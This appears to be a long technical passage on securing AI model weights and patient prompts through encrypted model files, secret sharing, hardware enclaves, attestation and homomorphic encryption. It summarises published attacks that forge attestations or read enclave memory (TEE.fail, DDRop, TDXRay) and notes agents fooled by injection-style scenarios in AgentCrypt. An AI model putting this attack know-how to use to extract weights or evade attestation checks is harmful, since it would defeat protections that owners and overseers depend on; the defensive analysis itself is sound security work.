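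Encrypting data on every memory access is slow without dedicated circuits. Lie, Thekkath and colleagues estimated that a Pentium processor of the time would need 1,792 clock cycles to decrypt one 128-byte block in software. They expected special hardware to take about 57 cycles, even with a stronger cipher and an integrity check. Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz later adapted a conventional operating system to XOM in *Implementing an Untrusted Operating System on Trusted Hardware*. Enclaves in current processors use a similar division of trust and add signed evidence of the running code.

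### Encrypted model files

For AI models, designers have mostly used per-part keys to encrypt the weights. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a file format that encrypts each tensor under its own key. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's matrix W_Q. The format extends Safetensors, a widely used format for publishing language models. A Safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor's name, shape and position, so software can load single tensors as it needs them. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable.

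To create a file, the model owner chooses which tensors to encrypt. For each one, the software generates a random data key, encrypts the tensor with it, then encrypts the data key with a master key and stores the encrypted key in the header. The owner then signs the header so that later changes to it can be detected. The encrypted tensors take up the same space as the originals, and ordinary Safetensors software can still open the file, but it reads the encrypted tensors as meaningless numbers.

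The header also carries two access policies. The program that loads the model checks one on the user's machine, and a remote service called a key broker checks the other before it releases a key. Only the second check can stop a user who controls the machine, because that user could modify the loading program to skip the first check.

Zhu and colleagues' procedure gives each encrypted tensor its own data key but wraps all the data keys under one master key, so anyone with the master key can open all of the tensors. To give two parties different layers, the owner would have to wrap the data keys separately for each party.

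CryptoTensors is designed to protect against someone who has the whole file but no keys. Zhu and colleagues assume that the key broker is trustworthy and leave key distribution out of scope. Within those limits, an owner can put an encrypted model on a public website. But authorised users decrypt the weights with ordinary software, and in the hospital's case this happens in the cloud operator's memory. The tensor names and shapes in the readable header also reveal a good deal about the architecture.

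### Weights that need a key for every query

Alam, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, wanted to avoid leaving an unlocked model in memory after a single check of the key. They encrypt only the weights, reasoning that most companies use published architectures. From one master key K, Deep-Lock derives a key k_i for each weight w_i, using the procedure by which the standard cipher AES expands its keys. It then locks and unlocks the weights as follows:

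locked weight w_i′ = S[w_i ⊕ k_i]

w_i = S⁻¹[w_i′] ⊕ k_i

S is a fixed substitution table, also from AES, that replaces each byte with another. S⁻¹ is the reverse table. The user must supply the master key with every query. With a wrong key, the weights decrypt to the wrong numbers and the model's outputs are no better than random guesses.

Alam and colleagues tested this on three small image classifiers, the largest with 1,250,858 parameters. The correct key restored the original accuracy, while accuracy with 100 random wrong keys averaged no better than chance. They also simulated a thief who has 10% of the training data and tries to retrain the locked model without the key, and accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. The same kind of attack had reached 82% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 79% on pictures of everyday objects against an earlier scheme, which uses a key to flip the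 signs of some of a network's internal sums.

The retraining test is encouraging, but Deep-Lock is weaker than AES because it applies the substitution step only once, while AES repeats it over many rounds and mixes the bytes in between. Anyone who learns an original weight can therefore compute its key as k_i = S⁻¹[w_i′] ⊕ w_i. AES key expansion is also reversible, so enough of these keys could reveal the master key.

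A more basic problem is that the decrypted weights are exposed. A reader of *Preventing AI Misuse*, a forum post that reviews Deep-Lock and three similar schemes, objected that all four at some point put the decrypted weights and the keys in the memory of an untrusted device. The reader couldn't see what they added to simply encrypting the weights when nobody is using them. Deep-Lock does expose the weights for less time, but an operator who watches the memory during one query can still copy them. Alam and colleagues suggest keeping the master key in a security chip, but the derived keys and the weights would still have to reach the processor. According to the post, the repeated decryption also more than doubled the time per prediction, and Llama 3.1 405B has over 300,000 times as many weights as the largest model in the test.

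*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) gives each user a separate credential for the same altered model. The owner multiplies values at chosen points in the network by secret factors, which later layers have to cancel. If the factor is α, the correction 1/α is split in two:

1/α = r_emb · r_key

The model file contains r_emb, and the user's credential contains r_key in encrypted form. For example, with α = 4 and r_key = 0.1, the file would contain 2.5, and multiplying the two gives the required 0.25. Without the credential, the layer can't make the correction. The credential works like a wrapped key, because the owner can encrypt the same r_key for many users without altering the model. A user who has a valid credential and can inspect memory will again find the missing number there.

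### Encrypting to a role

Public keys are awkward when the sender doesn't know who will be on duty as auditor next month. *AgentCrypt* avoids this problem by using identity-based encryption, which lets the sender encrypt to a role. Its agents work with databases in which every cell has its own access policy. An agent can fetch data only through a tool that encrypts each cell before returning it.

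In one example, a personnel agent asks an assistant agent to send the salary of an employee called Aron to his manager, Alice. The assistant confuses Aron with Aaron and fetches the wrong record. The tool has encrypted that record for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives it but can't decrypt it, and Aaron's salary stays private.

An agent that computes with several cells has to read them unencrypted. Conventional software around the agent, called a security wrapper, tracks these cells and applies the same rule as the label model, so that only someone entitled to all of them can read the answer. The wrapper joins the names of the cells' policies into a single string, such as "PolicyA_AND_PolicyB", and the key service issues the matching private key only to users who satisfy both policies.

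The rule also blocks leaks through conditions, like the one in the *diabetic* example. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. The choice depends on Charlie's salary, so the wrapper adds Charlie's policy to the answer and Alice can't open it.

*AgentCrypt* tested agents in 914 scenarios generated with the language model GPT-4o and checked by people. The agents acted correctly in about 84% of them, but in only 48% of cases where data had to pass through a chain of agents to the correct recipient. They were fooled in all 12 scenarios modelled on real attacks. No unauthorised party obtained readable data in any of the 914 scenarios, but the software encrypts every output regardless of what the agent decides, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation followed the design.

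Protection then depends on the policies attached to the cells. When the researchers deleted policies from 10 databases and made 120 queries for the affected cells, the system stopped each time without returning data. However, it can't detect a policy that is present but wrong. The agents and their wrapper work with readable data, so whoever controls their machine could read it, except in an optional mode that uses homomorphic encryption.

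### Changing keys and withdrawing them

Keys need replacing periodically, because the longer a key is in use, the more data a thief can decrypt with it. *Challenges with handling keys for secure AI* (Bitar et al., 2025) discusses how NIST sets a key's lifetime, called its cryptoperiod. Short lifetimes improve security, but re-encrypting large amounts of data takes time, especially with homomorphic encryption.

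Because the data keys are wrapped, replacing only the master key takes little computation. For a model file with 1,000 encrypted tensors, the software has to re-wrap 1,000 data keys, or about 32 kilobytes. Replacing the data keys as well means encrypting all 810 gigabytes again. An owner might replace the master key every few months but the data keys only after a suspected theft.

Bitar and colleagues describe a case where one set of keys protects both a model and its users' data, although the two need keys with different lifetimes. The users' data is usually more sensitive, but the server should delete it after each query, while the model stays on the server for a long time. With separate keys, the hospital could use a new key for every prompt, and the model owner could keep the key to the weights for months.

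Withdrawing access from someone who has already had it is harder. Suppose the hospital no longer wants the auditor to read safety scores. The operator can delete the auditor's wrapped keys, but the auditor may have saved the data keys inside them. The hospital can have the stored scores encrypted again under new data keys. The saved keys won't open the new files, but they will still open any old files the auditor copied. Changing the keys also can't protect scores the auditor has written down. If each score has its own data key, the old keys won't open any scores produced later.

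The same limit applies to models. *Preventing AI Misuse* lists as an advantage of Deep-Lock that an owner can replace a compromised key with negligible overhead. Replacing the key protects new copies of the model, but anyone with an old copy and the old key can keep using them. With CryptoTensors, the key broker can refuse the next key request, but it can't take back weights the user has already decrypted and saved.

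Access is hard to revoke with identity-based encryption, because the private key for "safety auditor" works for as long as people encrypt to that string. One remedy is to put a date in the string. If senders encrypt to "safety auditor, January 2027", the key service can end the auditor's access by not issuing the February key. But every legitimate auditor then has to collect a new key each month.

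Expiry dates can fail in other ways under homomorphic encryption. Bitar and colleagues point out that a user can take any old ciphertext c, subtract it from itself to get an encrypted zero, and add a new value v:

c − c + v = Encrypt(m − m) + v = Encrypt(v)

Here m is the old message. The user doesn't need to know it, so they can keep producing valid ciphertexts after a rule forbids further use of the public key.

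### Splitting the master key

Whoever holds a single master key can open everything, and losing it can lock everyone out. In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to reduce both risks by dividing a secret into shares. A set number of shares, chosen in advance, is enough to recover the secret, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. When two shares are required, the method relies on the fact that two points determine a line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

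Suppose that the master key is the number 7 and that any two of three parties should be able to recover it. The person who splits it picks a random slope, here 5, and does all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 11)

The secret is f(0), and the shares are the values at 1, 2 and 3:

| Party | x | 7 + 5x | Share f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
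| Hospital | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Model owner | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Auditor | 3 | 22 | 0 |

The hospital and the model owner can subtract their shares to find the slope, 6 − 1 = 5. One step back from the hospital's share gives f(0) = 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The model owner and the auditor get a slope of 0 − 6 = −6, which is also 5 modulo 11, and two steps back from the model owner's share gives 6 − 10 = −4, or 7. The hospital and the auditor are two steps apart, so they divide the difference between their shares by 2. Modulo 11, this means multiplying by 6, because 2 · 6 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11. Their slope is (0 − 1) · 6 = −6, or 5, and one step back from the hospital's share again gives 7.

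The hospital can't learn anything about the secret from its share alone. It knows that f(1) = 1, but for every possible secret s from 0 to 10, exactly one slope, 1 − s modulo 11, fits this share. Since the slope was chosen at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely. Real systems replace 11 with a very large prime number so that nobody can try every secret. To require k shares instead of two, they replace the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1.

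The threshold has to match the policy. If any two of the three shares are enough, the key can still be recovered when one party loses its share, but the hospital and the auditor could also recover it without the model owner. The labels require both the hospital and the model owner to agree before the auditor may read a safety score. A key that releases the score should therefore be split between those two alone, with both shares required.

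Splitting a key protects it only while it stays split. When two parties combine their shares in the ordinary way, the machine that combines them holds the whole key, as did the machine that created the shares. If the cloud operator owns either machine, it can copy the key from memory.

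## Running decrypted code inside protected hardware

An enclave on the operator's machine lets *run layers* use the key to the weights without exposing it to the operator. The code and data inside are decrypted, so the program runs like any other, but the processor prevents anything outside from reading them.

Enclaves differ in how much software they protect. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single program or part of one. Its newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. SGX fits function-level encryption better, since *score* could run in a small enclave that never receives the weights. But *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel is dropping SGX in favour of TDX. Designers who want one enclave per function will then need one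 virtual machine per function, each with an operating system that the parties must also trust.

### Isolation, measurement and attestation

As in XOM, the processor encrypts every value it writes to the memory modules. It uses a memory key that never leaves the chip, with the memory address as a second input:

C = Encrypt(K_mem, address, value)

The processor also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features inside the enclave, because they would let the operator follow the program step by step.

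This doesn't yet tell the hospital which program is running. The operator could start an enclave containing a program that copies every prompt. To rule this out, the hardware computes a hash of the program as it loads, called a measurement:

m = Hash(program image)

It then signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and a public key pk_E, which the enclave has just generated:

A = Sign(attestation key, (m, pk_E))

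Changing one byte of the program changes m. A hospital that knows the correct m can check the signature against the hardware maker's certificates and then encrypt data with pk_E. Only the enclave has the matching private key.

### One request from the hospital

Suppose the cloud runs all four functions in one enclave, and the model owner keeps a key service on its own premises. A request then goes through nine steps:

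1. The hospital, the model owner and the auditor agree on the enclave program, and each computes its measurement.
2. The model owner encrypts the weights and stores them in the cloud. Its key service keeps the data key, with a rule to release it only to a program with that measurement.
3. The operator starts the enclave. The processor creates a memory key, measures the program and disables debugging.
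4. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and gets an attestation document containing the public key.
5. The key service checks the document, wraps the weight key for the enclave and sends it. The enclave decrypts the weights.
6. The hospital's software checks the document too. It encrypts the prompt under a new data key and wraps that key for the enclave.
7. The enclave decrypts the prompt and runs *embed*, *run layers*, *decode* and *score*.
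8. The enclave encrypts the reply for the hospital and the safety score for the auditor. The operator forwards both.
9. The enclave erases the prompt, the hidden states and the cache.

| Key | Holder | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Memory key | Processor | Encrypts the enclave's memory |
| Attestation key | Processor | Signs the attestation document |
| Enclave's private key | Enclave | Unwraps keys sent to the enclave |
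| Weight key | Model owner's key service, then also the enclave | Opens the weights |
| Prompt key | Hospital, then also the enclave | Opens the prompt and the reply |
| Auditor's private key | Auditor | Opens the safety score |

The operator holds none of these keys. As their label requires, the hidden states still have no permitted reader, and the software in the enclave processes them. Step 8 is a declassification, since the agreed program specifies that the reply is released to the hospital and the score to the auditor. If that program also sent the prompt to the auditor, the hardware would still attest to the program.

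### The 2025 reference design

These steps follow the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 for a model owner, a data owner and a service provider. Its three components are the inference service, a procedure for encrypting the model, and an environment for building the enclave program. The service provider guarantees that its hardware isolates the enclave, measures the code correctly and keeps the attestation key secret. It may also restrict its own staff's access to the machines and to the interfaces that manage them.

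The enclave program is a general-purpose loader. Anyone can inspect it, so it must not contain any of the model owner's secrets. Because the model's architecture arrives as encrypted data along with the weights, the owner can keep the architecture secret, and the same loader can run many models.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the release rule and decrypt the weights. A service on the model owner's machine avoids this risk, but the owner has to build it securely and check attestation documents correctly. The third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves protected memory. An earlier RAND report on protecting weights effectively requires this option at its two highest security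 levels.

The hospital's prompts can also be encrypted in two ways. With end-to-end encryption, only the enclave can decrypt the prompt. In the other method, the cloud provider decrypts it on arrival and passes it to the enclave. The enclave still protects the weights, but the provider can read the patient's record.

All of this depends on what the enclave program does, so the design requires source code that the parties can audit. They must also check that the running program matches the source. If the model owner alone compiled it, the hospital couldn't rule out a hidden function that copies prompts. The most direct remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and should get exactly the same file.

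Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit the design to inference, leaving out training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. They also leave out the connections between accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. They warn that an insecure backup of the weights could defeat the whole system.

### Adding graphics processors

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and have their own memory. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and the company Mithril Security demonstrated how an owner could lease a model to an untrusted borrower. Their enclave hid the weights, measured usage and enforced an off switch. But the enclave ran on Intel's main processors. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) lists slow performance as one reason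 the demonstration wasn't ready for use.

A designer can bring a GPU into the protected region in two ways. One is to attach an ordinary GPU to the main processor's enclave and let only that enclave use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is not fully secure, because data travels between the two chips unencrypted. The other is to use a GPU with its own protected memory, encryption and attestation. Nvidia has offered such GPUs since its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

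A GPU with these features can receive data in two ways. In the first, only the GPU can obtain the decryption keys, and the main processor forwards ciphertext it can't read. In the second, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the GPU and sends it over a protected channel. With the second method, the hospital's *embed* function could start on the main processor, where software would split the prompt into tokens, and continue on the GPU.

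The second arrangement adds work whenever data crosses between the chips. The 810 gigabytes of weights for Llama 3.1 405B cross once, when the service starts. A 1,000-token prompt is only about 4 kilobytes at four bytes per token, and the hidden states can stay in the GPU's memory. The slowdown should therefore be small for ordinary conversations and larger if the software keeps moving the key-value cache in and out of the GPU.

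Spreading a model over several GPUs also raises a security problem. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory holds about a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B, so the model needs at least eleven. Hidden states then travel between GPUs over the connections that Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded. For the largest models, the hospital would have to ask separately how the provider protects those connections.

The hospital would also find it hard to check Nvidia's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a system that runs existing AI applications unchanged but depends on complex proprietary components. Slides by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) about the same research show that a user can turn on the protection with one command, but a security researcher has to work through undocumented functions and complicated exchanges between the two processors.

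### Services in use

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing in their clouds. Amazon's Nitro System goes furthest in excluding staff. Amazon designed it to give its operators no access and guarantees this in its terms of service. Outsiders can hardly verify this themselves, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group as third-party verification.

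Meta uses enclaves for Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described a problem with how such services connect attestation to an ordinary encrypted web connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert the connection, so that the client verifies a genuine enclave but encrypts its data for a compromised machine.

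Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol checks which software a server runs but not where the server is. The flaw affects Meta's service and Edgeless Systems' product Contrast, and was rated high severity. SC Media reports that an internet standards group is adding formal verification to its work on the protocol.

Amazon's customers rely on a contract and an outside review as well as the hardware, while users of Meta's Private Processing rely on their software reaching the enclave it has verified. In both cases, the attestation can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secure.

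### Spying on memory

Three attacks disclosed in the autumn of 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The signals between processor and memory pass through it, so an attacker can record or change them.

The first two worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap records encrypted data. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, WireTap's developers needed under $1,000 of hardware and less than 45 minutes to get a key that can sign false SGX attestations. They used a false attestation to join the test network of the Secret Network blockchain and received a secret that its enclaves were supposed to guard.

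Battering RAM uses a board that costs less than $50 to interfere with memory addresses. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the board grounds two address lines while the server is running. Two different addresses then lead to the same memory cell, so the attacker can copy ciphertext from one region to another. This gave the attackers read and write access to SGX memory and let them falsify attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

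In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the recording attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They trace the weakness to a change Intel made when it moved enclaves from personal computers to servers. Intel adopted deterministic encryption to increase the protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. With deterministic encryption, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Intel also gave up protection against replay attacks in the new design.

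Repeated ciphertext can reveal a value without anyone breaking the cipher. If the enclave keeps the variable *diabetic* at a fixed address, in a block of memory where nothing else changes, the ciphertext there has only two forms. An operator can submit two invented patient records, one with diabetes and one without, to learn which form means "true", and can then read the value for every later patient.

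Chuang and colleagues used this method on the key behind Intel's attestations. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang's team built an interposer with tweezers and soldering irons, connected it to an outdated logic analyser, and spent under $1,000. The attack then took four steps:

1. They worked out which addresses Intel's processor stores on which memory module, because their equipment could watch only one channel.
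2. They changed the operating system so that it placed the enclave's data on the module they were watching.
3. They forced the processor to empty its caches, and paused the enclave at chosen moments, so that its reads appeared on the memory bus.
4. They recorded the ciphertext while an Intel enclave signed a message.

Intel's signatures use ECDSA, which requires a secret one-time number k for each signature. The software processes k a few bits at a time, looking up each group of bits in a stored table that has one entry for every possible group. If the groups are four bits long, the table has 16 entries. If a value in use has the ciphertext that the attackers recorded for entry 11, the four bits must be 1011, the binary form of 11. For a 256-bit k, 64 such matches reveal the whole number.

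A single k is enough to find the private signing key d. The public part of a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and everyone can compute the hash z of the signed message. The numbers satisfy

s = (z + r · d) / k (mod n)

so that

d = (s · k − z) / r (mod n)

where n is a fixed public number. Take n = 11, z = 3, r = 2, s = 6 and k = 4. The bracket gives 24 − 3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. Dividing by 2 gives 5, the private key.

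Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation documents for both SGX and TDX. With it, they could certify their own attestation key and sign a document for any program, on any processor, without an enclave.

That also defeated Nvidia's protection. A user who checks a protected GPU also relies on the attestation of the virtual machine that controls it, which the team could now forge. The Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that Nvidia's own attestation doesn't name the virtual machine a GPU belongs to. The team therefore borrowed a valid attestation from a GPU in another computer and passed Nvidia's check while running a language-model interface with no enclave.

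In the hospital example, an operator with such a key could generate pk_E in ordinary memory and keep the matching private key. The hospital's software would accept the forged document and send the patient's record, and the model owner's key service would accept it and release the key to the weights. Neither the hospital nor the model owner would see anything unusual in the nine steps.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted a secret directly from a Secret Network enclave, so securing the attestation keys would not have been enough. AMD's newest processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone who is recording the memory bus. On these processors, the team extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

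### "Out of scope"

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Server enclaves were designed for data centres, where chip makers expect the operator to provide physical security.

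The hospital bought an enclave because it didn't want to depend on the operator. The security writer Bruce Schneier makes this objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He grants that the attacks need physical access, but considers this exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to protect against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use a threat model in which the attacker controls everything outside the enclave. They also quote the Confidential Computing Consortium's goal of making access by a machine's owner economically unattractive. The $1,000 price of an attack device would not deter a cloud company.

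The makers' position is more defensible if the hospital trusts the cloud company but fears its remote administrators, who can't install an interposer without physical access. A guarded data centre limits who has that access. But an attacker could extract a key from a server at home and use it to forge an attestation for an unprotected machine elsewhere.

Some services responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a protected virtual machine runs in a data centre. A stricter option is to accept attestations only from listed processors in secure buildings, which would make a key from a hobbyist's server useless. With either remedy, the hospital must again trust the operator's guards and technicians, though they are still fewer than all the people with administrator access.

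Better memory encryption would take longer. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a processor update cannot change the encryption in existing chips. In the meantime, software can make values less repetitive. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a suggestion to store a 64-bit counter with a random starting value beside every 64 bits of data. This would stop the ciphertext from repeating but double the memory the data takes up.

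The July 2026 ranking by Gekker and colleagues put confidential computing fourth and a tamper-resistant module for protecting model weights eighth. RAND's report on model weights calls for enclaves protected against physical attacks at its top two security levels. Intel and AMD say their general-purpose servers don't fully protect against such attacks.

### Dropped writes

An attack in September 2026 showed that hiding repeated values would not be enough. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer built from $159 of parts, not counting labour, that runs at the full speed of DDR5 memory. An attacker can install it in minutes during a single visit, after which the attack needs only software.

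DDRop makes the memory discard a write. The board corrupts the write command so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the module's error signal. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded. When it reads the address again, it gets the old value, which decrypts correctly. The processor has no guarantee of freshness, meaning it can't check whether an encrypted value is the latest one.

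On Intel TDX, trusted firmware keeps tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine may use. The firmware fills a new table with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker had left there, and the attacker's virtual machine can reach any physical address. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

- They corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine, with a 50% chance on each attempt of switching on its debug mode. The operator could then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original settings afterwards.
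- They started a virtual machine containing their own program and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. Intel's firmware then signed the false measurement.

TDX has an optional cryptographic integrity mode, which according to Intel (2026) adds a 29-bit check value to its memory encryption. This mode would stop the debugging attack, but not the forged measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks had only read its data.

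| Attack | Cost of device | Memory | What the device does | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | False SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Access to SGX memory, false SEV-SNP attestations |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | False SGX and TDX attestations, passing Nvidia's check |
| DDRop | $159 | DDR5 | Drops writes | False TDX attestations, access to TDX memory |

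### Attacks without a device

Researchers also broke enclaves in 2026 using only software, so the argument about physical access doesn't apply to these attacks. Most of them target AMD processors. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which misdirects memory traffic inside the processor while the server starts. A malicious host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

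*Mior* (2026) describes a related attack from September. When the server starts, AMD's security processor sets up a table recording who owns each page of memory. The attack redirects the processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so the processor's checks succeed but the real table never receives its protections.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that runs unauthorised code on the security processor of AMD's EPYC Milan chips and extracts the secret seed from which each chip derives its attestation keys. An update can block the attack, but it can't replace a seed that an attacker has already copied. A fourth attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data that a protected virtual machine leaves in the processor's cache. AMD registered it as a vulnerability.

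For a language model, the most direct attack is to recover the prompt while the software splits it into tokens. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on Intel TDX with a tool called TDXRay. The tokeniser looks up each piece of text in a table whose layout is public. The enclave encrypts the table's contents, but it shares the processor's caches with the operator's software. By blocking pages of memory and checking the caches, the operator can tell which entries the tokeniser visits. Each token produces a recognisable pattern of visits, so the operator can reconstruct the prompt.

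The attack happens on the main processor before the GPU receives anything, so a protected GPU doesn't prevent it. It worked on all three generations of Intel server processors that Hornetz and colleagues tested. In November 2025, they notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference.

Intel's threat model also excludes leaks through shared parts of the processor, and AMD places the techniques in *TDXRay* among known behaviours that are out of scope for its own enclaves. But unlike the memory attacks, this one can be fixed in software. Hornetz and colleagues wrote a tokeniser whose memory accesses look the same for every prompt, much as a server computing on encrypted values runs both branches of an "if" statement. It handles the 128,000 tokens of Llama 3.2's vocabulary, and they judged the slowdown acceptable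 because running the model takes far longer than splitting the text.

### Whom the hospital still has to trust

An enclave reduces the number of people who must be trusted, from everyone who administers the machine to a smaller group. That group includes the chip maker, because attestation documents are checked using its certificates. If the maker signed a false certificate or lost a signing key, an ordinary computer could be made to look like an enclave. If the model runs on an Nvidia GPU controlled by an Intel processor, the hospital has to trust both companies.

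The hospital must also trust the attested program, because a measurement identifies the code but doesn't assess its quality. If the program mishandles a specially written prompt, an attacker might take control of it inside the enclave, where everything is decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping the program small and removing every library it doesn't need. This is easier for a simple loader than for a virtual machine with a full operating system.

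Even a carefully checked program needs updates, and each update has a new measurement. Someone has to approve that measurement before the key service releases the weights and the hospital's software sends a prompt. The hospital could audit every version itself, but few hospitals have the staff. If it lets the model owner approve updates on its behalf, the owner could approve a version that copies prompts. An outside reviewer would avoid that conflict of interest but would be another party to trust.

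Whoever approves new versions also has to withdraw approval from old ones. Suppose an update fixes a vulnerability that let attackers take over the enclave. If the key service still accepts the old version's measurement, the operator can run that version, obtain a valid attestation for it, and exploit the vulnerability to get the key to the weights.

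## Computing on values that stay encrypted

Even when an enclave works perfectly, the hospital's prompt is readable inside the operator's processor. Homomorphic encryption removes that last readable copy. The hospital encrypts the prompt and keeps the only key, the server computes on the ciphertext without opening it, and the hospital decrypts the result:

Decrypt(Evaluate(f, Encrypt(x))) = f(x)

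An operator who records the server's memory gets only ciphertext. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978, but the known schemes could handle only limited kinds of computation until Craig Gentry described one for arbitrary computations in 2009.

### A toy scheme

A scheme that van Dijk, Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan published in 2010 uses only whole numbers. In a simplified version, the hospital chooses a secret odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit b, which is 0 or 1, it picks a small random number r and a larger one q, and computes

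c = b + 2r + 101q

To decrypt, it takes the remainder after dividing by 101, which leaves b + 2r, and then the remainder after dividing by 2, which leaves b:

b = (c mod 101) mod 2

Here are two encryptions of the bit 1:

510 = 1 + 2 · 2 + 101 · 5

411 = 1 + 2 · 3 + 101 · 4

The server doesn't know the number 101, but it can still add and multiply the ciphertexts:

| Server computes | Result | Remainder by 101 | Remainder by 2 |
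|---|---|---|---|
| 510 + 411 | 921 | 12 | 0 |
| 510 · 411 | 209,610 | 35 | 1 |

Adding the ciphertexts gives the exclusive OR of the two bits, and multiplying the ciphertexts gives their logical AND. Any digital circuit can be built from these two operations and the constant 1, so in principle the server could run a whole language model this way.

The random number r protects the secret. Without it, encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of 101, such as 505 and 404, and anyone could find 101 as their greatest common divisor. With numbers this small, an attacker could also try every possible secret. Secure versions use a secret thousands of bits long, and the ciphertext for a single bit is far longer.

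### Noise and bootstrapping

The quantity b + 2r is the ciphertext's noise. It is 5 in the first ciphertext and 7 in the second. Adding the ciphertexts adds their noise (5 + 7 = 12), and multiplying them multiplies their noise (5 · 7 = 35). Decryption works only while the noise stays below 101.

If the server multiplies the product by 510 once more, the noise rises to 35 · 5 = 175. The remainder after division by 101 is then 175 − 101 = 74, which is even, so the hospital decrypts a 0. The right answer is 1, because all three bits are 1, but the hospital cannot tell from the ciphertext that the result is wrong.

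Noise grows mainly with depth, the number of multiplications that must be done in sequence. If the server squares a ciphertext repeatedly, noise of 5 grows to 25, then 625, then 390,625, roughly doubling its number of digits each time. A longer secret allows more multiplications, but it also makes the ciphertexts longer and every operation slower. A language model has dozens of layers, each with several multiplications in a row.

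Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. Decryption is a computation, so the server can run it under encryption. The hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure on the noisy ciphertext. Since everything happens under encryption, the result is a new ciphertext of the same bit, and the server learns neither the bit nor the key. Decryption removes the old noise, leaving only the noise the procedure added. This works if the scheme can tolerate enough noise to run its own decryption and then at least one more operation, and a secret as small as 101 is far too small for that.

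With bootstrapping, a computation can be as deep as necessary, and the work required grows roughly with the number of operations. But each bootstrap is slow, so designers try to use few. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that runs GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Four optimisations reduced the number of bootstraps for each generated token from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544.

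### Packing vectors into ciphertexts

Running a model bit by bit would be too slow to be practical, so current systems mostly use CKKS, a scheme that Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. It encrypts decimal numbers and computes with them approximately, treating the encryption noise like rounding error. This suits neural networks, which tolerate small errors well.

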